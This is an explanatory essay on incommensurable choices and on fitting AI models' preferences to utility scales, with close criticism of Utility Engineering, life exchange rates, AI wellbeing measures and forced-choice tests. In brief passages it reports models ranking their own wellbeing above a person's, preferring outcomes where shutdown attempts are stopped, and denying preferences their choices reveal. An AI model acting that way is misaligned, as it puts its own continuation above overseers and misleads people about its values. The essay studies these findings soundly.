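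Those who believe in incommensurability have to explain what went wrong, or why nothing did. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that a career needs commitment to succeed, so constant switching defeats its purpose. Once someone has taken up music and come to appreciate it, her reasons for choosing law may no longer apply in the same way. This explanation is convincing for careers, but it wouldn't work for someone trading paintings she never intends to hang.

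Broome's reply is more general. When she chose music over law, she also implicitly chose it over any worse legal career, so she had already made the decision in step 2. She may change her mind, as long as she disowns her earlier choice, and she may then end up worse off without having been irrational. Endorsing both choices at the same time would be puzzling.

Chang distinguishes reasons we find in the world from reasons we create by an act of will. When two careers are on a par, the first kind can't settle the choice, but a person can commit herself to music and so give herself a new reason to stay with it. Someone who picks music without committing to it has no such reason to turn down the first swap. Chang's view doesn't help Raz's chooser either, because Chang thinks no choice between truly incomparable careers could be justified.

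### Hare's gambles

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers gambles whose prizes are incommensurable options. Suppose the woman can choose between two gambles in which a coin toss decides her career. The first includes a $10 raise whichever way the coin lands.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | Law with a $10 raise | Music with a $10 raise |
| **Gamble 2** | Music | Law |

If the coin lands heads, the first gamble gives her better-paid law and the second gives her music. If it lands tails, the first gives her better-paid music and the second gives her law. In both cases, neither outcome is better than the other, so she knows in advance that the first gamble won't give her anything better than the second would. Yet both gambles offer an even chance of law or music, and the first adds $10 for certain. Hare thinks she should choose the first gamble.

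The case for taking the $10 is clearer if we swap the sides of the coin in the second gamble, so that heads means law and tails means music. The first gamble is then better however the coin lands. Anyone who still thinks she may turn down the $10 must say that it matters which career goes with which side of a fair coin. The multi-utility rule also supports Hare, because every function in the set gives the first gamble a higher expected value.

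Philosophers on the other side give more weight to comparing outcomes state by state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus. But some state-by-state rules lead to trouble. Hedden criticises the rule that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and not worse in any other. With incommensurable options, this rule makes betterness go round in a circle. Here is an example with three equally likely states:

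| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | Better-paid law | Law | Music |
| **Q** | Law | Music | Better-paid law |
| **R** | Music | Better-paid law | Law |

P is better than Q in state 1 and not worse in the other two, so the rule ranks P above Q. It ranks Q above R because of state 3, and R above P because of state 2. All three gambles offer the same chances of the same careers, so it is hard to see how one could be better than another. Hedden argues that several influential arguments about parity and uncertainty fail because they rely on this rule.

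### Can one scale hold both careers?

If law and music are incomparable, on a par or only roughly equal, a single scale is at best an approximation, because placing music anywhere on it implies a ranking against law that doesn't exist.

A natural repair is to give each career a range of values instead of a single number, and to call one career better only if its whole range is higher. Suppose law has the range 1 to 2 and better-paid law 3 to 4. Better-paid law isn't better than music, so music's range must reach at least 3. Better-paid music is better than music, so its range must start above 3. That puts better-paid music's whole range above law's, so the small raise makes music better than law, which the repair was meant to prevent. The repair works for raises to one career but not for raises to both. Chang argues more generally in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges can't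 represent parity.

On Rabinowicz's account, each complete ranking that it is rational to hold can have its own scale. A person whose scale puts music first need not be wrong, even if her neighbour's puts law first.

On the vagueness view, "better" can be made precise in many ways, and each gives a complete ranking. A single scale that gets all the clear cases right matches one of these rankings, but that ranking is no more correct than the others. If we are instead just ignorant of how the options compare, exactly one ranking is correct. A scale might match it, though we may have no way to tell.

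Raz thinks it is a mistake to put companionship and money on one scale, and that anyone who sincerely accepted the result would be unfit for companionship. Chang's reply about friendship suggests that friendship and money can share a scale. If friendship is better than any ordinary sum of money, it ranks above all those sums, and someone who refuses to sell a friend is ranking the two correctly.

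## How have AI preferences over unlike outcomes been put on one scale?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues treated language models much as Thurstone treated his judges, but with items far more varied than handwriting specimens. Their 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty, a US government shutdown, Japanese citizenship for some AIs, and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They tested 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, all from 2024 or earlier. They released a preprint in February 2025 and presented a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

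### From answers to a scale

Each question presents its two options as observations about the state of the world. The model is asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and may answer only "A" or "B". Because the options are observations, the model is comparing two pieces of news, which is not quite the same as deciding which of two things should happen.

Asking about every pair would cost too much, so the researchers let the early answers determine which pairs to ask about next:

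1. They pair every outcome with two others at random, which makes 500 pairs. They put these pairs to the model and fit a first scale.
2. Among the pairs they haven't used yet, they look for outcomes that are close together on that scale and have had few comparisons.
3. They ask about 500 of these pairs and fit the scale again.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 about 17 times.

This comes to 8,965 pairs and, at 20 answers per pair, about 179,000 answers per model. From these the researchers estimate 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The most useful pairs are those whose outcomes the model values about equally. A model will nearly always prefer the kayak to the asteroid, so asking about those two adds little. Close pairs also connect distant outcomes through chains of choices on which the model's answers are split.

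GPT-4o's scale predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0% of the pairs that the researchers had held back. The same procedure scored 50.3% on a simulated chooser that answers at random, so the method doesn't find a good fit in pure noise. But almost any chooser with consistent habits would score better than a random one. The test also ignores how lopsided the choices were, so an outcome that won 11 times out of 20 counts the same as one that won all 20. The 92.0% is therefore evidence about the order of the outcomes, but provides little evidence about the gaps between them.

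The right baseline for GPT-4o's average of 90.3% for its favoured answers is the random chooser's 58.7%, not 50%. Twenty tosses of a coin rarely give exactly ten heads, so the side that comes up more often averages about 59%.

Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for circular choices. They write that the rate of circular choices falls below 1% for the largest models, but their figure for GPT-4o is about 2.5%. They give it as a logarithm, −1.61, and their graph uses logarithms to base 10. A rate below 1% would need a logarithm below −2, the lowest mark on the graph's axis. A rate of 2.5% is small, but 500 outcomes form 20.7 million sets of three, so about half a million of them are circular if the sample was representative.

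The random chooser's logarithm on this measure, −0.484, corresponds to 33%, but coin tosses should produce a circle only 25% of the time, since two of the eight ways to settle three pairs are circular. The measure may therefore count something besides strict circles, in which case the 2.5% isn't exact either.

### Better models, better fits

The preferences of more capable models fit a single scale better. The study describes this as coherence emerging with scale, but its graphs plot the fit against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, not model size. The exam score has a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy of the fit and 0.87 with how decisively a model chooses. Circular choices become less common as the score rises.

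One explanation is that weaker models have no stable preferences. Another is that they misunderstand some of the questions, which could make their choices look incoherent even if their preferences were stable. These trends are consistent with both explanations.

The fitted scales of more capable models are also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text.

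The scales barely changed when the researchers altered the questions in ways that kept their meaning. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and inserted the questions into long records of software work. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the scores from the different versions correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on superficial features of the question. These tests don't show what happens when new wording changes a question's meaning, which matters a good deal when the outcomes are lives.

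### Lotteries and internal activations

If the gaps between scores are meaningful, they should also predict how a model ranks lotteries. Suppose receiving nothing scores −1.0 and receiving $100 scores −0.6. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule, an even chance of either should score −0.8, the average of the two. Mazeika and colleagues added such lotteries to the list as separate items and compared their fitted scores with the averages the rule predicts. The error tended to be smaller in models with higher exam scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

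Lotteries and choice rates are separate ways to get a cardinal scale, so they needn't agree. In this study they agree only approximately, with average errors on the graph of roughly 0.3 to 1. If the graph uses the same units as the study's picture of five outcomes on a line, an error of 0.3 is larger than the distance spanned by the mug, the $5,000 and the three hours of translation.

The researchers also tested lotteries that didn't state the probability of each outcome. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 should be close to the average of the scores for individual Democrats winning, weighted by how likely each is. The errors were again smaller in more capable models, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.68.

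A related test checked whether models value actions according to their likely outcomes. In one of 20 scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out and leaves. If a model scores promotion at 1 and burnout at 0, it should score working hard at 0.7 and not working hard at 0.2. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely, which suggests that the models' scores depend partly on their ordinary knowledge of how such things turn out.

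In some tests, the researchers asked open questions instead of offering a choice between "A" and "B". For example, they asked which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the painting with the highest score. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, which is far above chance because a museum has many paintings. These choices were hypothetical, but later experiments have tested behaviour with something at stake.

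Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the scale inside the models. When a model processes a description of an outcome, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that weights and adds up these numbers, to predict each outcome's mean and variance. In Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the probe predicted choices little better than chance. In larger models, it predicted them almost as well as the scale fitted directly to the choices.

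The paper concludes that larger models contain representations of utility. The result shows that a model's activations for a single outcome, read on its own, carry information about how that outcome will fare in comparisons. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it chooses. A probe might pick up how pleasant or alarming a description sounds, which would predict many of the choices between kayaks and asteroids. A researcher could test whether the model uses the information by altering the activations the probe relies on and checking whether the choices change accordingly.

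### How the exchange rates work

The most widely repeated results from the study are its exchange rates between lives. They come from outcomes that describe a number of units of some good, such as the rescue of *N* people from a given country. After fitting the usual scale, the researchers draw a curve through the scores for each good *X*:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the number adds the same amount to the score. The slope *a* determines how steeply the score changes with the number, and *b* is the score of a single unit. The researchers exclude any good whose scores lie too far from its curve. To find an exchange rate, they calculate how many units of one good have the same score as a given number of units of another.

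Suppose that *N* units of good X score ln *N*, and *N* units of good Y score 1 + 0.8 ln *N*. One unit of Y scores 1. To score 1 with X we need *e* units, or about 2.7. For larger amounts the answer changes:

| Units of Y | Score | Units of X with the same score | X per unit of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.84 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.68 | 108 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 6.53 | 683 | 0.68 |

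So the exchange rate between X and Y depends on the quantity. One Y is worth nearly three X, a hundred Y are worth about a hundred X, and a thousand Y are worth fewer than 700 X. The rate is constant only if the two curves have the same slope.

The exchange rate also depends on which good we start from. One unit of X scores 0, and so does 0.29 of a unit of Y, so starting from X makes a unit of Y worth 3.5 X instead of 2.7. Mazeika and colleagues combine the comparisons in both directions to make their published rates consistent, then express them all relative to one good. The resulting list is simple, but it doesn't show how the rates depend on quantity.

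Even a constant exchange rate can mislead. A model might always score the rescue of Japanese people 0.2 higher than the rescue of the same number of Americans. If the slope of both curves is 1, one Japanese life is worth 1.2 American lives. If the slope is 0.1, the same advantage makes one Japanese life worth 7.4 American lives. The rate is higher because the number of people affects the score less, not because the preference for Japanese people has grown. A rate of ten to one means that changing the nationality affects the score as much as saving ten times as many people, which could be because nationality matters a lot or because the number matters very little. The people who offered about the same sum to save 2,000 birds or 200,000 would produce extreme exchange rates between species because the number mattered so little to them.

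Exchange rates depend only on which outcomes have equal scores, so unlike the gaps between scores, they don't change when the scale is stretched or squeezed. Their weakness is that they rely on the curve, especially beyond the quantities in the questions. In the study's graph of wellbeing for particular individuals, the amounts run from about a tenth of a year of healthy life to about ten years, but the axis for the resulting exchange rates runs from one hundred-thousandth to one thousand. At those extremes the rates depend on the formula, because no question used quantities nearly that extreme.

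A logarithmic curve also rises without limit, so however low a good starts, enough units of it will outscore any fixed amount of another good. This rules out trumping in advance. Even for Anna, the curve would imply that some amount of another good outweighs a rescue.

Mazeika and colleagues used a more direct method for money at different times. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, they estimated the amount at which the model would switch to waiting. GPT-4o's switching points closely matched a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a future payment falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Human choices often follow the same pattern. A similar search for switching points between lives would show how the exchange rate varies with the number of people.

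### What the published rates say

In the results for GPT-4o, Nigerian lives have the highest value, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American lives. Both the February 2025 preprint and the conference version describe GPT-4o as willing to trade "roughly 10 lives from the United States for 1 life from Japan" and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a forum post that introduces a follow-up by the blogger Arctotherium, quotes a larger ratio, with Nigerian lives worth roughly 20 times as much as American ones. The national ratios differ partly because they use different reference countries.

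The rate of one American life to five Norwegian lives is best read as an illustration rather than a measurement. It comes from a diagram of how retraining might work. Norway isn't among the eleven countries in the results. The American life is also worth more in the diagram, whereas Americans come last in the results.

GPT-4o also appears to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which the authors call selfish. But the graph of the underlying scores labels one recipient "You" and lists an AI agent developed by OpenAI separately. A model trained mostly on text by and for people may not take "you" to mean an AI in a question about years of healthy life.

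The researcher Olli Järviniemi raised a more general objection soon after the preprint appeared. Someone who hears that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life might expect any of the following:

- If a government asked it for advice in a war, it would recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person.
- If a charity asked for a cost-benefit analysis, it would count each Japanese life saved as ten American ones.
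- If it ran a company, it would accept ten times as many deaths at work among American employees as among Japanese ones.

Järviniemi thought the study provided very little evidence for any of these. Researchers could test them by putting the model in simulations of each situation and changing only the nationalities. The study's researchers had instead asked the model to choose between short descriptions, fit two layers of curves to its answers, and found where the curves met.

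Members of the study's team replied that values about hypothetical situations are still worth studying, since most people would be worried if someone said he hated the people of some country, even without proof that he would harm them. Mazeika added that the questions concerned terminally ill people who would otherwise die, that several other phrasings gave similar results, and that the logarithmic curves fitted very well.

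The reply is partly right, because a consistent bias in hypothetical answers is a reason to look for bias elsewhere. But the comparison with hatred supports only the claim that the model has some preference between nationalities. The ratio of ten to one is a much more specific claim, and a good fit to the curve doesn't show that the ratio would carry over to military advice or workplace safety.

### The baseline problem

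The questions present outcomes as news, so each answer depends on what the model assumes about the rest of the world. One outcome on the list is that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation. A model might give it a low score because of a preference against high interest rates, or because the news implies that inflation is out of control. Similarly, stopping an attempt to shut the model down implies that somebody tried to shut it down.

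Assumptions may differ between models, so their scores aren't perfectly comparable. Mazeika and colleagues report seeing little distortion in practice, but think a shared baseline would strengthen comparisons between models, such as the finding that their scales become more alike.

The problem also affects exchange rates within a single model. The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist compared news of two people saved from malaria, one in Nigeria and one in the United States. The news from Nigeria is plainly good, but the news from the United States is more worrying because malaria is so rare there that a case might signal an outbreak. Someone could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria while valuing the two lives equally. Mazeika answered that the study's questions avoid this problem because people everywhere suffer from terminal illnesses.

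That answer deals with malaria, but the questions are also ambiguous about who dies. When told that 500 people from one country have been saved, the model needn't conclude that the people in the other option died. Nostalgebraist therefore rewrote the questions to specify in each option who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker, although the rates still weren't exactly one to one.

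Mazeika pointed out that the new wording describes different states of the world, so we should expect different scores. He also reported that the exchange rates move much closer to one when a model reasons before it answers. Both points count against treating ten to one as the rate at which GPT-4o values lives. That rate comes from quick answers to a particular question, and the rewritten question is closer to what most people mean by trading one life for another.

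Some biases remain when the wording changes. Arctotherium's follow-up used a similar method on other models and, according to *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, found only one that treated races and sexes roughly equally. But the follow-up shares the original method's assumptions, so it is stronger evidence that the pattern recurs than that the ratios are accurate.

### Utilities as a coordinate system

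In the view of Mazeika and colleagues, utility is only a coordinate system for whatever values a chooser has. This is their answer to an objection they anticipate, that putting everything on one scale imposes a cold, calculating morality on the model. A model that cares about honesty and one that cares about money can both have utilities, just as any town can have a latitude. The scale also makes claims about a model's values testable, because some sets of choices can't be represented on a single scale.

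Mazeika and colleagues are right that having utilities doesn't make a chooser a utilitarian. Complete and transitive preferences of any kind are enough, including those of a film-goer who compares seats by row and considers other features only when two seats are in the same row. One problem with their comparison of utilities to coordinates is the claim that utilities make both distance and direction analysable. Coherent preferences alone determine only the order of outcomes, and distances require further assumptions about choice rates or lotteries.

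The authors also say that utilities can measure trade-offs across domains that are otherwise incomparable. If they mean only that money and art have no natural common unit, a scale may well supply one. If they mean incomparable in Raz's sense, the scale is no longer neutral, because it ranks every outcome above, below or level with every other and so adds comparisons that weren't there.

Strict moral constraints fit utilities so badly that the authors concede utilities are not a complete account of value, though they call them necessary for one. People who think some outcomes can't be compared would also dispute that utilities are necessary, and would probably prefer a set of utility functions to a single one.

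### Finding a zero

A preference ranking shows whether one outcome is above or below another, but not whether either is good or bad for the model. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) try to separate good outcomes from bad ones. They study "functional wellbeing", meaning that a model behaves as though some things are good for it and others bad. They don't claim that current models are conscious.

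There is more than one way to measure wellbeing, even in people. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which they infer from what someone chooses, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience is while it lasts. The two can differ, as when a diner always orders the hottest curry but suffers while eating it. Self-reports are another source of evidence, and they can differ from both, for instance if the diner is too proud to admit he is suffering.

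Ren and colleagues measure functional wellbeing in several independent ways and find that the measures agree more in larger models. They report that insults and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) lower functional wellbeing, while kindness and creative work raise it. They also designed inputs, called euphorics, that raise it without making the model less capable.

We would expect the measures to agree if they all reflected a single underlying quantity. However, models also learn from human writing that insults are unpleasant and kindness is welcome, and larger models have learned more of this. A model that applied this knowledge to every kind of question would also give matching answers. The agreement between measures is therefore better evidence that the model behaves consistently than that it feels anything.

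Ren and colleagues also report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Choices between pairs of experiences can't determine this point, because they leave the zero of the fitted scale arbitrary.

One remedy is to score experiences relative to stopping, much as researchers score tasks relative to opting out. Suppose three conversations score −0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, and the model ends the first when it can but continues the other two. The score for stopping must then lie between −0.4 and 0.2, and we can shift the scale so that stopping scores zero.

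Combinations offer another way to fix the scale's zero point. Suppose that when a model has two experiences, the score for the pair is the sum of the separate scores. Adding 1 to every score would raise that sum by 2 but the pair's score by only 1, so we can't shift the scale without breaking the rule. An experience is then good if adding it to another improves the whole. This requires the scores to be additive, but goods don't always combine so simply. Adding money to a peace deal made it worse in the eyes of people who held the disputed issues sacred.

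In experiments by Ren and colleagues, models tried to end bad experiences when they could, and their use of a stop button correlated with the wellbeing measures. This suggests the scores are related to the models' behavior. But the correlation can't confirm where zero is on the scale, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. A better test is whether models switch from staying to leaving near the proposed zero.

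Even then, the zero would depend on what stopping leads to. A model might end a tedious conversation if a pleasant task comes next but continue it if the next user is abusive. Changing what happens after stopping could therefore move the zero without changing how the model ranks the conversations.

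## What does a forced choice between two options hide?

Mazeika and colleagues accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. Under that rule, a chooser's preferences look complete even if there are pairs of options she can't rank.

Economists call this an identification problem, because several different sets of preferences would produce the same choices. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that if we assume someone's preferences are complete, we can read them straight from her choices. Picking law over music then means she finds law at least as good. Without that assumption, it may mean only that she doesn't prefer music.

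### What an even split can mean

Suppose a researcher asks a woman many times to choose between law and music, and she picks each half the time. The table gives four explanations and what each predicts when the researcher changes the question.

| Explanation | Law and music swap places on the page | Law becomes slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent | Still an even split | She nearly always picks improved law |
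| She has a preferential gap and picks at random | Still an even split | Still close to even |
| She has firm preferences, but they change from day to day | Still an even split | Still close to even |
| She picks whichever option comes first | She switches careers | Depends on why she has the habit |

Swapping the order of the options can reveal a habit of picking the first one, and slightly improving one option can reveal indifference. Neither test distinguishes a gap in preferences from firm preferences that change. With a person, we could ask again a minute later, since a choice based on mood would usually stay the same and an arbitrary one might not. This is harder with a language model, because no mood carries over to a fresh conversation, and in the same conversation the model can repeat its earlier answer.

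Surveys have a similar problem. An even split might come from a population in which everyone is sure of their preference, with half preferring law and half preferring music.

### Is a decisive chooser a complete one?

*Utility Engineering* measures completeness indirectly, by how often a model gives its favoured answer on average. This average confidence rises in more capable models, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as "a form of emerging completeness".

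But completeness allows for indifference. Someone indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences, yet if she tossed a coin each time, her average confidence would be 58.7%. Someone with many gaps in her preferences who always says "music" when she has no preference could score 100%. So average confidence doesn't show whether preferences are complete.

GPT-4o's 90.3% is also compatible with many gaps in its preferences. A chooser who was certain about three-quarters of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would also average about 90%. GPT-4o's certainty probably varies more gradually across pairs. The study also deliberately picked pairs that were close together, so the undecided share of all possible pairs would be smaller.

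An appendix to the study covers pairs in which neither outcome won 70% of the answers. In these pairs, GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, in either order. When the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it chose based on the options themselves.

Mazeika and colleagues think models express indifference by always picking "A". Their main evidence is that the fitted scales predict held-out choices much better after averaging over both orders of the options, which turns these answers into a 50/50 split. This shows that the habit was hiding a pattern in the other answers. But averaging would help whatever the reason for the habit, because it stops the scale from treating a preference for a letter as a preference for an outcome. A model might also fall back on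 "A" because it has a preferential gap or can't make sense of the comparison.

The sums in the example also don't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car or has a preferential gap, because they jump from $3,000 to $10,000. If it is indifferent, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it has a preferential gap, it might keep answering "A" at $4,000 or $6,000.

### Testing for a gap with four items

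The philosophers' small improvement argument can also serve as a test of preferences. Slightly improving one of two options should make a person prefer it if they were indifferent between the two, but not if they had a preferential gap, meaning that they neither preferred one option nor were indifferent.

Suppose a chooser picks law over music half the time, but picks an improved version of law over the original 99% of the time. A scale with equal noise for every item then implies that the chooser also picks improved law over music 99% of the time, as with Savage's pony and bicycle. If the chooser picks improved law over music only about half the time, no scale of this sort fits the choices.

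A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item, like the one in *Utility Engineering*, can represent a strong preference for improved law over law alongside near-indifference between either one and music. Suppose law, improved law and music have mean utilities of 0, 0.1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.02, 0.02 and 2. The model then predicts that improved law is chosen over law 99.98% of the time, because the 0.1 advantage is large compared with the noise in the utility of either legal career. Improved law is chosen over music only 52% of the time, because 0.1 is small compared with the noise in music's utility.

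We can rule this out by improving music too. Suppose improved music beats music 99% of the time but beats law only about half the time. If improved music also has a standard deviation of 2, it needs a mean of about 6.6 to beat music that often, but with that mean it would beat law almost every time.

Changing the numbers doesn't help. Improved law can beat law easily but not music only if music varies much more than law. The same pattern for improved music requires law to vary much more than music, so both patterns can't hold at once. If each improvement beats its original 99% of the time, whichever original varies less must lose to the other career's improved version at least 99% of the time. If the choice between the original careers splits 55 to 45 rather than evenly, the figure is still at least 98%.

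The next table compares the chooser's answers with three models.

| Choice | Chooser with a gap | Equal noise | Separate variances | Noise shared within each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law over music | Half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Improved law over law | Nearly always | 99% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Improved music over music | Nearly always | 99% | 99% | 99.98% |
| Improved law over music | About half | 99% | 52% | 53% |
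| Improved music over law | About half | 99% | 99.95% | 53% |

Only the last model fits. It assumes that whatever makes law look attractive at a given moment makes improved law look attractive too, and likewise for the two musical careers. In this example, the noise shared by careers of the same kind has a standard deviation of 1, the noise specific to each career has a standard deviation of 0.02, and each improvement is worth 0.1. When the chooser compares two legal careers, the shared noise cancels out and she can easily see the improvement. When she compares law with music, the shared noise remains and is large enough to hide the improvement.

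Thurstone's full equation allows for this through the correlation *r*, which here would be above 0.999 within each kind and zero between kinds. The formula in *Utility Engineering* has no correlation term, so it can't represent the pattern.

However, a good fit for the last model wouldn't prove that the chooser's preferences have a gap. Taken literally, the model describes a woman whose enthusiasm for law and music rises and falls, but who has a complete ranking at every moment. Mixture models explain the answers similarly, by assuming that a chooser switches between several rankings. The test can rule out indifference, and with it every Thurstonian scale with independent noise, but it can't distinguish a gap from changing preferences.

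Testing a language model this way would take only four outcomes, such as $3,000, $3,100, a car, and the same car with a full tank of petrol. Twenty answers per pair would easily distinguish 52% from 99%. But they wouldn't establish that the original split was even, because ten picks out of twenty are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

### Letting people avoid the choice

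Another approach is to let people postpone the choice at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to pay for more time to decide. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tried this with choices involving lotteries and concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a liking for flexibility. A person who knows what she prefers today might still pay to keep her options open in case she feels differently next week.

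Their own experiment let participants leave a choice to chance instead of delaying it. Each participant picked a winning colour, red or black, and then made 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls. Drawing the winning colour paid €15. The first urn's contents were known and went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. The second urn held an unknown mixture that stayed the same. Participants could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then choose for them.

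Someone with a definite estimate of her chance of winning with the unknown urn should tick this box at most once. If her estimate is 40%, she is indifferent only when the known urn also gives her 40%. Yet 17 of the 35 participants in the main analysis ticked it at least twice, usually in consecutive choices. In a second experiment, which replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50, 90% of participants ticked the box at most once. So people don't seem to ask for a coin toss merely because two options are close in value.

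These samples are small, partly because Cettolin and Riedl left out people who made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list (20 of the original 55 in the first experiment). Another possible explanation is that some people prefer a coin toss between the urns to either urn because the toss spreads the risk. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), therefore makes the narrower claim that about half the participants violated the combination of complete preferences and certainty independence, a condition under which such a toss is never better than both urns. A further experiment was designed to separate the two explanations.

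Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) find in *Difficult Decisions* that people choose to randomise for three reasons: indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. A request for a coin toss is therefore also ambiguous, though less so than a forced answer.

### Letting people say "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had a main sample of 639 people compare pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn from their rankings, ignore any "I don't know" answers, and later choose a gamble for them.

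Over 50 questions comparing gambles, 39% of people answered "I don't know" at least once. That answer came up in only about 3% of comparisons, and indifference in 4.5%. People seemed to understand the difference between the two answers. When both gambles were identical, 93% said they ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to report indifference between similar gambles and to answer "I don't know" for gambles with very different payoffs.

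People seem to have been unsure about what they wanted, not just about the word of the day. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants the exact odds, 37% still said at least once that they didn't know. Making the gambles harder to assess, by hiding some payoffs and disguising others in formulas, had a much larger effect and raised the figure to 76%.

The same 639 people also answered the questions when they had to rank one option above the other. Their choices were intransitive far more often, and indifference and missing preferences could explain about a third of the violations. They also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had expressed when "I don't know" was available. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in preferences that people were unaware of. 95% of participants reversed at least one preference, but that figure isn't very informative, because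 at a 14% reversal rate almost anyone who answers more than 40 questions will do so by chance. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people said they didn't know, which is better evidence, though a hard question could produce both careless errors and honest doubt.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choice probably captures people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments like theirs. That conclusion is reasonable for gambles that differ only in two sums of money. It may not hold for items of different kinds, since people more often said they didn't know when the gambles were far apart.

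### Giving GPT-4o a neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested whether the lack of a neutral answer could explain GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives by nationality. They asked about every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study, in both orders, and repeated each question three times. One version used a four-point scale that forced GPT-4o to lean towards one country. The other added a fifth point in the middle, "No preference".

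On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries had the same score. Khan and colleagues argue that the ranking is largely a product of the question. Their experiment reproduces the general finding of unequal values, but it doesn't test the size of the exchange rates because they averaged ratings instead of fitting curves.

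The two results conflict less than they seem to, because someone can be indifferent, or have no preference, and still break ties in a consistent way. The woman who always says "music" when she is undecided would do this. Her forced answers would show how she breaks ties, which matters when somebody has to break one, but they wouldn't show that she values music more.

Chatbots may also give neutral answers because developers train them to avoid offensive statements, and "No preference" is the safe reply to a question about whose lives matter more. Mazeika and colleagues observed that a model might deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, even though its choices favour them. Similarly, an employer who favours applicants from his own town may say in a survey that where applicants come from makes no difference to him.

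Comparing unequal numbers of people would help distinguish these possibilities. A model that values all lives equally should choose "No preference" between saving one American and one Japanese person, but prefer saving ten Japanese people to saving one American. If it still chooses "No preference", it may be avoiding the subject, or it may have a preferential gap that even a large difference in numbers doesn't close. Asking it to choose between saving ten Americans and saving one would then show whether it avoids all such comparisons or only those between countries.

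Even on less sensitive subjects, the number of points on the scale can affect the answers. Khan and colleagues had five models compare cover letters rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For five of the six contrasts, the average ratings differed significantly depending on whether the scale had four, five or six points, though the differences were small.

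### When the right answer is "can't tell"

A neutral option is useful only if models use it in the right cases. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using questions that have a correct answer. They described the preferences of imaginary agents to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, then asked what those agents would prefer. Some descriptions settled the question and others left it open.

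Suppose an agent ranks four items A, B, C and D, from best to worst. Her ranking doesn't determine whether she prefers A and D together or B and C together, because the first pair has both the best item and the worst. On questions like this, all four models almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained 20.

When the models could answer freely, their accuracy on open questions was far lower than on settled ones, and was close to zero in several settings. Hosseini and colleagues counted an answer as wrong even if the model stated the assumption behind it, but counting those answers as right hardly changed the gap. Letting the models write code didn't help with the bundles, because the models built the same assumption into their programs.

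Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks but also caused new errors. When the descriptions gave only some of an agent's rankings, the option made Gemini better at recognising questions those rankings left open, but Claude began to choose it even when the answer followed from the rankings given. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b made this mistake without prompting, declaring two items incomparable before checking every chain of comparisons that might connect them.

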